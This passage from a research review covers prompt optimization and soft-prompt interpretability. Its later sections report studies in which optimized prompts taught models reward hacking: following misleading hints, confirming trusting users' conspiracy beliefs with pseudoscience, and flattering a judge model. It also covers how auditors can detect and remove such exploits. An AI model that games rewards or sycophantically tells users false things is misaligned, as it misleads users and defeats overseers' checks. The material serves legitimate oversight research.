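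When such a word appeared in a description, the model gave the associated answer too often on questions containing that word, but there was no such bias on average for words missing from the description. This is more useful to a developer than a description of the task, because they already know the task but may not know about the shortcut. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and it includes the same ten soft prompts at several stages of training. Ramati and colleagues note that one could test for causation by editing the description, turning it back into a soft prompt and checking whether the behavior changed too.

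### A trained translator

InSPEcT depends heavily on which layers the user picks. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that most of the 1,024 possible pairs of layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produce nonsense. A user who knows the right answer can find a good pair by comparing descriptions with it, but someone inspecting an unknown soft prompt would have to choose the layers using other soft prompts. When Kongsomjit and colleagues did that for a large set of classification tasks, InSPEcT didn't name any of the correct labels in the test tasks.

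The researchers instead trained a copy of the same Llama model to translate soft prompts into written task descriptions, using pairs of the two. They trained one version on 539 varied language tasks, with ten paraphrases of each description. They then sampled ten descriptions for each new task and gave them to the original model as ordinary prompts. They chose the description that performed best on training questions and scored it on test questions.

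When typed in as prompts, the translator's descriptions kept about 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13 percent for InSPEcT's descriptions. Performance here means how much the model's output overlaps with the right answer. The average score was 0.22 for the translator's descriptions and about 0.7 for the soft prompts. About 84 percent of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task.

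The 32 percent figure understates the translator's quality. The true task descriptions did only slightly better than the translator's, so even a perfect translation of this kind would have lost most of the soft prompt's performance. The rest must come from what the descriptions leave out, perhaps the exact form of the expected answers. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task rather than how the soft prompt performs it.

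Some of the method's incorrect descriptions are fluent. For a soft prompt that rated movie reviews on the five-point SST-5 scale, it produced a description of sorting sentences into invitations, requests for retweets, and other information. A reader could not detect this error from the text alone, whereas gibberish would at least show that the method had failed.

The translator would also be a poor safeguard in the résumé scenario. It learned to produce each task's official description, so given a biased soft prompt for ranking résumés, it would probably produce the official description of that task.

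### Learned words that a model can define

The way a soft prompt is trained affects how well the model can describe it. In *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, the model couldn't clearly explain the soft prompt for "Be concise." when its vectors came before the user's message. One of its attempts was "Rewrite." The researcher then trained the vectors in place of a word inside short phrases such as "Be ___." and "Please ___." After this, all the model's descriptions were correct, and one was exactly "Be concise."

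The two versions affected the model's behavior about equally, closing 97 and 99 percent of the gap between no instruction and the real one. So two soft prompts with nearly the same effect can differ greatly in how well the model describes them. The experiment covered only three targets. On the third, an ornate literary style created by activation steering, the descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" but also "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer", which the researcher thinks the model made up.

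Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had already used a similar idea at Google DeepMind in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added one new word to Gemma 3 4B's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" paired with answers that had a particular quality. They then asked the model what the word meant and tested its explanation by putting it in place of the word in prompts. This method, which they call plug-in evaluation, checks an explanation by its effect on the model's answers instead of by how plausible it sounds.

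The experiment covered seven qualities, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. The learned words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. Full descriptions closed 83 percent, and the first one-word synonym the model offered closed 25 percent. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the descriptions closed only 32 percent of the gap, while the learned word closed 103 percent.

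To produce each full description, Gemma answered 12 questions about the word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarized the answers as a prompt. Gemini may sometimes have described patterns in the answers, such as frequent use of "like", instead of what Gemma reported about the word. The resulting description can still be good, so a good description doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma can explain what the word does.

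In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word that produced single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for it. When they typed "Give me a lack answer" after a question, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because models respond to them in a way that people wouldn't expect.

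A person might guess that a "lack answer" has something missing, so the name may overstate the difference. But not every unusual word in the request has this effect. When Hewitt and colleagues tested "record", another of Gemma's synonyms, the answers didn't get shorter. Nearest-neighbor projection can't cause the mismatch here, because "lack" is an ordinary word that the researchers typed as text.

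## Do the long prompts written by current optimizers explain their own gains?

GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, three well-known optimizers, write long prompts in plain English that only partly explain their own gains. Some of the advice in these prompts has the effect a reader would expect. But prompts can also improve when the optimizer learns from wrong answers, and one passage that helped a great deal made a false claim about the task.

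### How three optimizers write a prompt

The proposer model in OPRO never saw the target model's answers, so it couldn't know what the target was doing wrong. Newer optimizers give the proposer more to work with. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe this loop:

1. Pick a prompt from a pool. To be eligible, a prompt must have the best score so far on at least one validation question. This keeps prompts that handle unusual questions well, even if their average is lower.
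2. Run the target model on a small batch of training questions and record its reasoning, tool calls and answers.
3. Collect a score and written feedback for each answer, such as the error message from a program that failed to run.
4. Show the current prompt, the record and the feedback to a proposer model, which looks for the causes of failure and writes a revised prompt.
5. Test the revised prompt on the same batch. If the score goes up, score the prompt on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.

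When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation questions.

In one experiment, GEPA optimized a program that answers HotpotQA questions by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's replacement has sections on the purpose of the query, lessons learned and practical strategy. It tells the model not to paraphrase the original question, and to look for the larger entity that the first document mentions but doesn't cover. The program's score with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 38 to 69 percent.

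That advice makes sense for the task, and some evidence suggests that such advice matters. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score over six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Because the prompts also helped a model from another company, their effect is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

MIPROv2 was developed from a method that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It writes instructions using information about the program and its data, collects solved examples from the training questions, and uses a statistical model of past scores to decide which combinations of the two to try.

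A reader of a MIPROv2 prompt may credit the wrong part of it for the gain. When Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, instructions alone left the score at 38 percent, while instructions with examples raised it to 58 percent. On another task, which involves asking an outside model for help without revealing private information, instructions alone scored higher (91.9 percent) than instructions with examples (83.4 percent).

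*TextGrad* (2024) borrows its terms from the training of neural networks, where a gradient shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. TextGrad uses written criticism instead of numbers. A language model explains how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that kind of answer, and finally the prompt is ready for a rewrite. The comparison is with the chain rule of calculus,

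$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial p},$$

where $L$ is the error, $y$ is the answer and $p$ is the prompt. The criticism of the answer stands in for $\partial L/\partial y$, and the criticism of the prompt for $\partial L/\partial p$.

The resulting prompts read like advice because the proposer reads about a task or about past failures and writes instructions for next time. But these optimizers, like OPRO, score only whole prompts, so they don't test whether any particular instruction caused the improvement.

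### Do the criticisms have to be correct?

If criticizing particular answers improves a prompt, criticism based on wrong information should work much less well. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered the questions, wrote the criticism and revised the prompts.

The researchers used the science questions of GPQA Diamond and two sets of very hard reasoning problems. In Web of Lies, the model must work out which of three people are telling the truth, and in Multistep Arithmetic it must calculate with invented operators. In some runs, they gave the optimizer wrong answers to the training questions. For GPQA they marked the option after the right one as correct, and for arithmetic they added a random number to the true answer. In other runs they gave no answers, or replaced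 the two rounds of criticism and the rewrite with a single request for a better prompt.

The table covers runs that accepted every new prompt without testing it first, with 30 runs per condition.

| Change to the optimizer | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of right ones | no significant drop on any task |
| No answers | significant drop on Web of Lies only |
| One request instead of three steps | significant drop on Web of Lies only |
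| Only reword the prompt, with no training questions | no significant gain over the starting prompt |
| Only ask for a better prompt, with no training questions | significant gain on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic |

Wrong answers may still have done some harm. Each comparison in these runs had a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), so it could easily have missed a small one. Melcer and colleagues also ran versions that tested new prompts before accepting them. They ran these only five times per condition, so they had a 12 percent chance of detecting even a large effect.

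Another optimizer also did fairly well without correct answers. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes a method in which one model compares the outputs of two prompts and another rewrites the prompt with the worse outputs. Leaving out the correct answers made little difference on six of nine reasoning tasks but lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 14.1 points on the other three.

Melcer and colleagues also trained prompts for 100 steps on the same 30 questions. Accuracy on those questions hardly changed after the first ten steps, whereas ordinary gradient descent would start to memorize such a small set. Prompts trained on consistently wrong answers didn't teach the model to give those answers. Lumer and colleagues, by contrast, found that their optimizer copied training answers into a prompt.

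The researchers think this happens because optimization mostly teaches general habits, such as writing out reasoning, keeping answers short enough to fit a length limit, or not giving up too early. A model can suggest these habits after reading almost any failed answer, even if it misdiagnoses the failure. If so, the final prompt may describe a useful habit accurately, even though the recorded criticism that led to it explains the failures poorly.

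Looking at the model's work still helped, since the full method did better than simply asking for a better prompt on both Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic.

### A false claim that raised accuracy

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies shows how advice can work and still mislead a reader. It had eight sections on solving logic puzzles, covering tracking tables, contradictions and final checks. Melcer and colleagues tested each section alone and tested the prompt with each section removed in turn. The most important section was an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early, because "these puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

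"Unknown" is sometimes the right answer in Web of Lies, but Claude gave it much too often. A strong instruction against answering "Unknown" therefore corrected more answers than it made wrong.

The false claim came from a mistake by the critic model, the one that wrote the criticism. In this version of the method, the critic model had to judge answers without seeing the correct ones. When Claude answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle, the critic model wrote that all three were telling the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The next steps turned this error into a general rule, and later revisions made the rule stronger.

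When the critic had the correct answers, the prompts usually contained milder advice, such as trying several methods before concluding "unknown". This advice described the puzzles more accurately, but Claude often followed it only partly and gave up anyway.

The section's surface meaning explains its effect if we read it as a command, because it tells the model to stop answering "unknown" and the model stops. But the section is wrong as a description of the puzzles. Someone who used this prompt to learn about the task would form a false belief, and the test score would give them no reason to doubt it.

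Finding a prompt like this may also depend on the number of attempts. In a follow-up on Web of Lies, choosing among five new prompts at each step did significantly better than accepting every revision, but testing a single new prompt before accepting it did not. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from trying more prompts. This fits Chen's finding that writing many prompts and keeping the best one can match a more elaborate optimizer.

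### Do clearer edits go with better scores?

Gong and Wen looked for patterns in 2,095 prompt revisions from MIPROv2 to see which kinds of advice usually help, using five models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, politeness, irrelevant information and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared revisions that raised a feature's rating with those that didn't, in five groups of tasks.

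A direct comparison would be unfair if the optimizer made one kind of edit mostly to weak prompts. Gong and Wen therefore estimated the probability $e$ that a revision would raise the feature, given the earlier prompt's length, accuracy, model and other recorded details. If $\bar{P}$ is the overall share of revisions that raised it, each revision received the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} \bar{P}/e & \text{if the revision raised the feature,} \\ (1-\bar{P})/(1-e) & \text{if it did not.} \end{cases}$$

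Suppose half of all revisions make a prompt clearer, but 80 percent of revisions to weak prompts do. Among weak prompts, a revision that clarifies gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and one that doesn't gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. These weights make the two groups more alike before they are compared.

Of the 60 tests, 11 were significant at the 5 percent threshold, when about three would be expected by chance. Only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Revisions that raised the rating for irrelevant information had accuracy changes 6.0 points lower than other revisions, and those that encouraged self-monitoring had changes 6.2 points higher. Both results come from the "sequential reasoning" group and rest on a single dataset, in which the task is to join the last letters of words.

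Clearer prompts did no better. The estimates for clarity were negative in all five groups, from -0.6 points on commonsense questions to -6.0 points on math. None was statistically significant after the correction, so they aren't evidence that clarity does harm. But if optimizers raised accuracy mainly by explaining tasks more clearly, the estimates should have tended to be positive.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o's ratings don't capture what makes a prompt clear to a model. Gong and Wen checked the ratings against simple counts of words and phrases, and only 7 of 19 expected relationships appeared. They also report that the counts reproduce their main patterns, but the ratings and counts disagree in one of their examples. On the last-letters task, more irrelevant information was associated with lower accuracy, but a higher word count, which was meant to stand for irrelevant information,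 was associated with accuracy 9.7 points higher.

A search for particular phrases in the revisions found two more associations that survived correction. Adding phrases such as "make sure to" was associated with lower accuracy on math, and asking for brevity was associated with lower accuracy on logic problems. The math result came mostly from one dataset, and the models already answered 97 percent of the math questions correctly, so edits had little room to help. The researchers repeated the word counts, without the full adjustment, on 17,708 revisions from TextGrad and GEPA and found similar directions.

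### Why past revisions can't settle the cause

Optimizers may make a helpful instruction look worse than it is by adding it to prompts that are already performing poorly. For example, an optimizer might add "make sure to check every step" after a run of failures. Similarly, hospital patients who receive strong medicine often do worse than other patients, because doctors give it to people who are already very ill. Weighting can correct for the details that Gong and Wen recorded, but not for the rest of the optimizer's history.

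Revisions also change several things at once. A new prompt may add a request for reasoning, a warning and two examples, and the data can't show which of them changed the score. In about a quarter of the revisions, a request for step-by-step reasoning appeared alongside a phrase such as "make sure to".

Gong and Wen acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have found causes. Their small experiment shows why this caution is necessary. In the observational data, adding step-by-step wording was associated with 4.8 points lower accuracy on math, though the result wasn't significant. When they added a structured request for steps to a prompt themselves, a small Qwen model's accuracy on 25 GSM8K questions rose from 28 to 60 percent. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiment used a much weaker model and also told it how to mark its answer. But only the experiment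 deliberately changed the prompt while keeping the questions the same.

To measure the effect of an edit, researchers would have to add it to some prompts at random and leave it out of others. They can use the existing data to choose which edits to try.

### "JSON only", followed by reasoning

A model may stop following an instruction that is still in its prompt. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the proposer. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

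The starting prompt for HotpotQA instructed the model to return "a single JSON object and nothing else" (JSON is a standard format that programs can read). It also instructed the model to cite its sources, answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the text didn't contain the answer, and use at most 20 words. The optimizers received only an exact-match score, which depends on whether the answer has the same words as the reference answer. The scoring program took the first JSON object it found, so text before the object didn't lower the score.

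Claude could write at most 200 tokens per response during optimization and the main tests. All three optimizers met the preregistered criteria for damage. For example, the share of responses with invalid citations rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 percentage points.

Han and Kim then noticed that several kinds of violation rose and fell together. Many responses had begun with reasoning and reached the 200-token limit before the JSON object appeared. The rules counted such a response as violating every requirement about its content, even though it contained no answer to check. This accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. The researchers tested the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

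| Measure | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
| Exact match | 1,024 | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Responses with no readable answer (%) | 200 | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Responses with no readable answer (%) | 1,024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Responses that open with reasoning (%) | 1,024 | 2.7 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 25.7 |

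With the higher limit, citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt, and performance on the other two content requirements hardly changed. Han and Kim therefore corrected their first reading and concluded that the optimizers had led Claude to reason before answering, despite the instruction to output only JSON, and had not made it cite badly or guess when it should abstain.

The optimized prompt still contained that instruction. Across HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, the key phrase of each requirement remained in 61 of 63 cases. A developer who checked the optimized prompt would have seen that it still required JSON, but a program that accepts only JSON would have rejected many of the responses.

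The instruction hadn't worked well before optimization either. Under the starting prompt, 90.4 percent of HotpotQA responses broke the JSON rule, mostly because Claude wrapped the object in code block markers. Most programs can easily strip those markers, but a paragraph of reasoning is harder to handle and uses more tokens.

These findings come from one target model and three runs of each optimizer per task, and the researchers decided to test the higher limit only after seeing the first results. No SQuAD 2.0 responses were truncated, so the problem doesn't arise on every task.

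### A hidden effect or two conflicting instructions?

If the optimized prompts openly asked for reasoning, a careful reader could have seen that "explain your reasoning" conflicts with "output only JSON", and predicted that the model would sometimes follow one and sometimes the other. If they didn't, the prompts had an important effect that their words didn't reveal.

Han and Kim's paper doesn't include the optimized prompts, so readers can't use it to judge whether the text of those prompts explains their gains. Han and Kim checked only for the key phrases, so they would count a requirement as present even if the next sentence contradicted it.

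Prompts from related experiments make an open conflict more likely. The Web of Lies prompt included instructions to "show your complete reasoning process with no gaps" and to format the final answer exactly as requested. One of the edits that Gong and Wen printed is "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly". Proposer models evidently tend to write instructions for visible reasoning, and the lenient scoring did not penalize it.

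In an intermediate case, a prompt might describe the steps for solving a two-part question without asking the model to write them down, and the model might write them down anyway. A reader could then understand why the reasoning appeared but might not have predicted it. Researchers could separate these cases by deleting every sentence that asks for an explanation and checking whether Claude still opens with one.

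Visible reasoning may not explain the whole gain in accuracy either. Han and Kim didn't test its effect separately. With the higher limit, TextGrad's prompts raised accuracy by 35.6 points, or about 107 of the 300 questions that had an answer. Only about 116 of all 450 responses opened with reasoning. Reasoning could account for the whole gain only if nearly all of those 116 responses were to questions with an answer and nearly all turned a wrong answer into a right one.

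The optimized prompts may also have included an instruction to answer in fewer words. The starting prompt allowed up to 20 words, and exact match gives no credit for a full sentence, even if it contains the right name. This is a guess, but it would also help explain the gain on SQuAD 2.0, where exact match rose from 0.350 to at least 0.720 with every optimizer.

Han and Kim also tried scoring a response as zero if it broke any requirement, and telling the proposer which requirement it broke. At the 200-token limit, the share of GEPA's responses that were strictly valid JSON rose from 19.2 to 73.7 percent, while exact match fell from 0.536 to 0.474. TextGrad's share rose from 63.6 to 78.4 percent, while its exact match fell from 0.517 to 0.377. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt. The GEPA and TextGrad proposers could write prompts that made Claude follow the format much more often, but its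 answers became less accurate. We would expect this if reasoning helps, though the searches may also have differed in other ways.

### Which part of the prompt produced the gain?

Ablation gives more direct evidence than reading. Kulin and colleagues did more than remove the role from the prompts written by their optimizer, SAPO. They also put back the original wording of the task instructions or the context, and removed the output format. These are the changes in the optimized prompt's score, in points out of 100:

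| Task | Original task instructions | Original context | No output format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −6.4 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| TweetEval | −3.9 | −1.6 | −8.4 |
| XSUM | −8.1 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| CommonGen | −5.5 | −0.05 | −5.2 |
| GSM8K | −28.0 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Average | −10.4 | −0.3 | −3.5 |

The new task instructions contributed most to the gains, and restoring the old ones lowered the score on every task. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from an optimized prompt, because the instructions are the part that tells the model what to do. The output format mattered most for classifying tweets, where the scoring program requires an exact label.

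The columns aren't quite comparable, since the researchers replaced some parts and deleted others. The exact zeros for context on two tasks may just mean that the optimizer had barely changed the context.

The 28-point drop on GSM8K is also hard to interpret, because Kulin and colleagues don't specify which model they used for the ablation. SAPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 31 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 11 points with GPT-4o-mini. If the ablation model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, the task instructions would account for nearly the whole gain. If it was GPT-4o-mini, the mixed prompt would be much worse than the original one, which would mean the old instructions clashed with the new parts around them.

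In either case, the result applies to the whole block of task instructions, so it doesn't show whether accuracy depended on a detailed procedure or on a brief request for steps.

### How much of a long prompt is padding?

In at least some cases, most of the text that an optimizer adds to a prompt isn't needed for the gain. Singhal and colleagues used two optimizers, TextGrad and PrefPO, on 148 prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each prompt had requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad's versions were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. The two did about as well, with 84.5 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 82.4 percent of PrefPO's passing all 20 attempts.

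For one of these prompts, TextGrad's version had 4,002 characters, PrefPO's had 350, and the version from a PrefPO variant that makes only minimal changes had 302. All three passed every time, so more than nine-tenths of the TextGrad version's length was unnecessary for passing the test.

Shorter prompts don't always work as well. The minimal variant kept prompts to 2.2 times their original length, but only 75.7 percent of them passed all 20 attempts. Some of the added text in longer prompts probably helps, but we can't tell which parts from length alone.

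On the nine reasoning tasks, about 34 percent of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, measured by repeated three-word sequences, compared with 1.4 percent for PrefPO. Some of this repetition probably comes from the solved examples, which share a layout, so not all of it is useless. TextGrad's prompts for these tasks reached about 10,000 characters, but their average accuracy was 85.0 percent, slightly below PrefPO's 87.5 percent.

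Singhal et al. also had 16 colleagues rate some of the prompts for readability, precision and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts scored 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's scored 2.60. The raters barely agreed (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so people may differ a lot on whether an optimized prompt is easy to understand. The researchers were also evaluating their own method, PrefPO.

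Text that looks like padding can have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that would lower accuracy without contradicting the task or omitting information the model needed. The prompt it found added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request to answer a question in a certain format. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition math problems fell from 76 to 10 percent. The model ended most of its responses by copying the placeholder from the format instruction instead of filling in its answer.

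Few readers would guess that those harmless-looking facts could make a model misread a format instruction. GEPA had searched for the worst case, so ordinary padding is unlikely to do this much damage. But anyone shortening an optimized prompt should measure the effect of each cut, even when the deleted sentence has nothing to do with the task.

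## Can an auditor learn what was optimized by reading the prompt?

An auditor who reads an optimized prompt can often find the main exploit that the search discovered, but can't rule out others. The argument for reading is that prompt optimization changes only the prompt and leaves the model's parameters frozen, so whatever the search learned must be in the text. If $q_0$ is the frozen model, $p_0$ the starting prompt and $p$ the optimized one, the model's answer $y$ to an input $x$ follows the distribution $q_0(y \mid p_0, x)$ before the search and $q_0(y \mid p, x)$ after it.

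But a text can store information that a reader can't learn from its words alone. When a regular customer asks a bartender for "the usual", the words determine the drink, but a stranger who overhears them can't tell what it is because the rest of the information is in the bartender's memory. Similarly, an optimized prompt's effect depends on the model $q_0$, and an auditor can read the prompt but not the model. In one search, the prompt "Let's do it:" more than doubled PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the math questions, and nobody could have learned from those words what had changed.

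### Three reward functions with a deliberate flaw

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested how often optimized prompts do state what the search learned. They built three settings where a model could earn more reward by exploiting a flaw:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The reward function favored following the hint when there was one and answering correctly otherwise.
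- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users described false or speculative ideas, such as a suspicion that their tiles were tracking them. Notes from past conversations showed that some users followed AI advice uncritically and others were skeptical. The reward function favored agreeing with the trusting users.
- In Word Chain, the model linked words through familiar phrases (ROCK to ROLL to DICE, via "rock and roll" and "roll the dice") and then criticized its own chain. A language model graded the whole response, so admitting a weak link could lower the reward.

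The researchers optimized prompts with GEPA and trained models with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. They checked whether the GEPA prompt described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

In all three settings, a large majority of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described the exploit. Trained models that hacked at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

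One GEPA prompt for Targeted Sycophancy describes the exploit explicitly. It instructs the model to search the user's history and decide whether the person is a "Skeptic" or a "Believer". The model should debunk the user's suspicion if they are a skeptic, meaning someone who consults professionals and checks facts, and treat it as "objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech" if they are a believer. By contrast, the reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes included statements that they didn't believe the user's ideas, and it very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

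Optimized prompts can also reveal harmless parts of a reward function. The prompts for this setting often recommended sending skeptical users to mental health professionals. This matched the reward function's requirement that responses to those users suggest talking to a human.

The comparison favored prompts in some ways, though. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose settings where a model can hack without reasoning about it first. They note that hacking in programming tasks usually takes planning, which makes it easier to detect in the chain of thought. They also knew each exploit in advance because they had built it in. An auditor who doesn't know the exploit has a harder job, so the share of prompts that describe an exploit probably overstates how many would reveal it to that auditor. Almost anyone could identify the exploit from the prompt about believers, but other prompts may be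 less explicit.

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) comes closest, because it uses GEPA's prompts to find out how agents had learned to succeed. The agents could request information through a designated channel, but the prompts for one small model, Qwen3-4B, contained rules for making predictions from visible features of the task. This explained why the agents could do well without using the channel. The paper prints the prompts from all three searches for Qwen3-4B, but for the other models it prints only the prompt from the most successful search, which may not be typical.

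### Prompts, chains of thought and weights as audit records

| Record | What an auditor can read | What it can miss | How an auditor can change the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompt | one text that applies to every input | effects that the words don't state, and habits the model already had | edit the text |
| Chain of thought | the reasoning behind one response at a time | choices the model makes without writing them down, and inputs nobody has tried | no direct way |
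| Weight update | a very large set of numbers | nothing that training changed, but the numbers don't explain themselves | mainly more training |

A prompt has a big advantage over a chain of thought because an auditor can read the prompt before anyone uses the model. A chain of thought might not reveal a strategy for dealing with trusting users until one writes in. Some models also run without a chain of thought, and others may reason in language that people can't follow.

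Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly compares changing a model's weights, choosing among its sampled answers, and revising its prompt. Wahi argues that prompts make some changes easy to find, such as copied examples, instructions to use outside tools, and new output rules. Developers can also compare versions and restore an old one. But Wahi warns that readable text doesn't make behavior transparent, because a one-line edit can change behavior a lot and a long addition may hardly change it.

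The paper describes an incident from a production system, though it reports no new experiments on language models. A revised prompt adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent but didn't change the system's precision at identifying defects. Someone reading that prompt might have taken the vocabulary for a style guide.

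In another incident Wahi mentions, incorrect labels led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. An auditor who reads only the final prompt can't see a deletion, so an audit should also compare the final prompt with the starting one.

### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

If a prompt describes an exploit openly, an editor can delete the description and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization, and had a language model do it. Models given the edited prompts generally hacked less. The reward the search had optimized fell, while the true reward, which measures what the researchers wanted, rose. So the original prompts had contained useful advice as well as exploits, and the editor could at least partly separate the two.

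The researchers illustrate this with a shortened version of the prompt about skeptics and believers. After sanitization, only two instructions remain. The first is to write that there is no scientific evidence and to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue. The second is to give professional-sounding recommendations, such as therapy. The experiments didn't combine shortening with sanitization, so the measured results don't apply to this exact text.

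The sanitized version no longer treats trusting users differently, but it could still do harm outside the experiment. A user whose employer really was monitoring them would also hear that there was no evidence and that they might be stressed. The true reward wouldn't reveal this problem if all the simulated users had false or speculative ideas. Sanitization removes an exploit that someone has recognized, but the rest of the prompt still reflects the questions used in the search.

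### The jargon that was left behind

In a few cases, the sanitizer deleted the main description of the exploit and the model still hacked, though less often. Biddulph and Carroll traced this to phrases the sanitizer had left in the prompt. Some were examples of the hacking behavior, which a model can imitate without an explanation.

Another was the role "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script." Some hints in Hinted MMLU were fake Python scripts that seemed to grade the model's answer. The role made the model copy the script's answer more often, although it contains no instruction to copy anything.

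In Targeted Sycophancy, the leftover phrase was an instruction to use jargon like "Neurological", "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" (RFID tags are small radio chips that identify objects), with no request to agree with anyone. In the full prompt, it appears under the formatting and style heading, next to a request for a serious, empathetic and professional tone.

The earlier parts of the prompt show where these words came from. "Neurological" fits the replies to skeptics, which cite neuroscience. The other three fit the replies to believers, which cite covert surveillance, embedded technology and quantum mechanics. When an editor deletes the rules for the two kinds of user, most of the remaining vocabulary still fits a reply that confirms a conspiracy.

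Suppose a user writes that their tiles are tracking them. The instruction requires the model to sound professional and use words like "Surveillance" and "RFID". The model could do this while explaining that RFID tags can't do what the user fears, but a serious text full of this jargon is more likely to explain how a chip in a tile might work. Biddulph and Carroll found that the instruction tends to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

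They don't test why, so this account is inferred from the prompt. It resembles the opening-line explanation for "Let's do it:". The example also shows that the problem extends beyond soft prompts, because the model received exactly the words a person would read.

### What the prompt doesn't record

An optimized prompt describes at most how the search changed the model's behavior, so it may not mention anything the model already did. Biddulph and Carroll encountered this problem in an early version of Word Chain. The user's message asked the model to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism even before optimization. Because the model was already exploiting the flaw, the search could succeed without adding an instruction to do so. The researchers fixed this by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.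 An auditor would therefore have to measure how the model behaves with the starting prompt, as well as read the optimized one.

A prompt is also an incomplete guide to what reinforcement learning with the same reward function would teach a model. In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as training the weights did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA may have failed to find them. The gap narrowed but didn't close when the researchers gave GEPA examples from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. This helped even when they left out that model's reasoning, so the method could help explain a trained model that doesn't write out its reasoning.

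A commenter on *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* suggested a way to look for behavior that the prompt leaves out. Researchers could give the trained model and the prompted model the same inputs, average the difference in their activations, and try to interpret that difference. It would be less convenient to interpret than a prompt in plain English.

The prompt doesn't record why the search kept an instruction, either. Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Reflection in the Dark*, call GEPA's optimization a black box. In their example, GEPA started from a defective prompt for GSM8K and lowered accuracy from 23.81 to 13.50 percent. Their method, VISTA, proposes labeled hypotheses about what is going wrong, then rewrites the prompt in a separate step. The labels would give an auditor a better history to read, but they could be wrong even when the new prompt works well. A mistaken criticism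 produced one of the best prompts for the Web of Lies puzzles.

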